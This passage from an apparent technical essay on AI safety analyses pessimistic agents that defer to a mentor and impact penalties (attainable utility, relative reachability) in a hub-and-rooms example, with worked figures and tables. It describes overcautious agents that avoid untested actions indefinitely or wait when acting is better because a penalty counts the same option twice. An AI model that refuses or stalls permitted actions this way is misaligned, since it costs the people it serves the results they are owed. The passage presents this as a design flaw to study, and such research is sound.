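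Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or lets the mentor act.

The model μ_E can represent either world-model uncertainty or reward uncertainty. If E is the first use of a shredder, the reward might stop because the shredder catches fire and destroys the robot, or because the owner needed the papers and nothing the robot does afterwards can make up for their loss. The agent avoids the shredder in both cases, without having to find out which kind of uncertainty it faces. This is useful for a designer who can't list the possible disasters, but it also means that the agent can't tell whether to test the shredder with a blank sheet or ask the owner about the goal.

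This caution only partly responds to the three tests. As the agent gains experience, the models it still considers come to predict the same results for its usual behaviour. But its doubts about an unprecedented event remain, because only the event itself could settle them. If the mentor uses the shredder and the reward continues, the agent can rule out μ_E. Otherwise it will avoid the shredder indefinitely, even if no further evidence is coming. It avoids unprecedented good events for the same reason.

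The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If it initially gives the true model a probability of 0.1, and μ_E is a hundred times less likely, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor take every action at first can raise the probability of the true model before the agent starts. The general version is also too hard to compute, and its performance guarantees hold only in the limit.

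Even an extremely pessimistic agent doesn't simply copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is.

### Counting the same option twice

In the hub example, adding a penalty as an extra precaution does harm if the agent already plans well. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that plans for the human's message should wait in the hub if the chance p of a message at each step is above about 0.26. Otherwise it should enter B, for an expected return of 6.3.

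We can now add an attainable-utility penalty that counts only losses, weighted by the agent's current belief about the goal, with a coefficient of 1. The agent gives up 8.1 in attainable utility by entering B if the goal is C, which has a probability of 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3 × 8.1 = 2.43. Entering B now seems to be worth only 3.87. Waiting is still worth 8.1p/(0.1 + 0.9p), because an agent that knows the goal loses nothing it needs by entering the right room. The agent now waits whenever p is above about 0.08.

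| Chance of a message per step | Best choice | Choice with the added penalty | Expected return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Enter B | Enter B | 0 |
| 0.1 | Enter B | Wait | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | Enter B | Wait | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | Wait | Wait | 0 |

The agent waits too often because its ability to go to C is counted twice. The value of waiting already includes the chance that the agent will hear "C" and be able to go there, and the penalty also subtracts the loss of that ability from the value of acting now. With a penalty coefficient above about 2.6, the agent would wait even if no message could ever come.

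If the penalty fails the goal test and keeps the original odds after the message, the agent incurs a penalty whenever it enters a room, so waiting no longer avoids it. With a coefficient of 1, the threshold for waiting returns to about 0.25, which is nearly correct, but only by coincidence. Because the odds stay fixed, entering C still incurs a penalty of 0.7 × 8.1 = 5.67 times the coefficient after the human has said that the goal is C. The reward for going there is 9, so the agent will stay in the hub if the coefficient is above about 1.6.

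Double counting is a problem only if the agent already plans for what it will learn. An agent that plans with the mean reward and doesn't anticipate a message always enters B. It needs a penalty to make it wait, and the correct size depends on p. A designer who later improves the agent's planning should therefore remove or recalculate the penalty.

### Penalties computed in the wrong model

The opposite error is to rely on a penalty designed for uncertainty about goals when the agent also misunderstands the world. Attainable-utility and reachability penalties depend on predictions of what the agent could do after it acts. If those predictions are wrong, the penalty can fail to discourage the action it was meant to prevent.

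Suppose the doors in the hub example lock permanently behind the agent, but the agent believes they open from the inside. It thinks it could enter B, return to the hub and reach C with a delay of only two steps. It calculates that entering B reduces the attainable utility for C from 8.1 to 7.29, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.81, or about 0.24, which is a tenth of the true figure.

With p = 0.5, the correct choice is to wait, for an expected return of 7.4. But the agent believes that entering B is worth 8.3, or about 8.0 after the penalty, so it goes in. It receives 6.3 on average, and if the message is "C", it finds that it can't get out. Its belief about the goal is correct throughout. The agent would wait only if the coefficient were above about 3.8, and a designer who shared its belief about the doors would see no reason to set it that high.

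An agent that is merely unsure about the doors can also get the penalty wrong, depending on how it handles that uncertainty. Suppose it thinks the doors are equally likely to lock or to open from the inside.

| How the agent calculates the penalty | Penalty for entering B |
|---|---|
| Uses the true model, in which the doors lock | 2.43 |
| Calculates the penalty in each possible model and averages the results | 1.34 |
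| Averages the transition functions, then calculates one penalty | 0.44 |
| Assumes that the doors open from the inside | 0.24 |

The third figure is so low because the averaged model treats attempts to get out as independent, as in the earlier door example. Here, this mistake removes about two thirds of the penalty that the agent's beliefs justify.

An agent can also underestimate a loss because it doesn't know what it could have reached. The 2018 implementation of relative reachability counts undiscovered routes as missing, so an agent that had never found the way to C would receive no penalty for losing access to it. Krakovna and colleagues let their agents explore each grid for thousands of episodes, which largely avoids the problem in a small simulation. But a robot that meets an irreversible choice for the first time in someone's home hasn't done that exploration.

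A designer could instead use the largest penalty under any model the agent still thinks possible. In the hub, this would be 2.43 until the agent tested a door, and would fall to 0.24 if the door opened from the inside. This would account for uncertainty about both the goal and the dynamics, and a harmless test could reduce the penalty. But if no such test exists, the agent will be as cautious about a door that opens from the inside as about one that locks.
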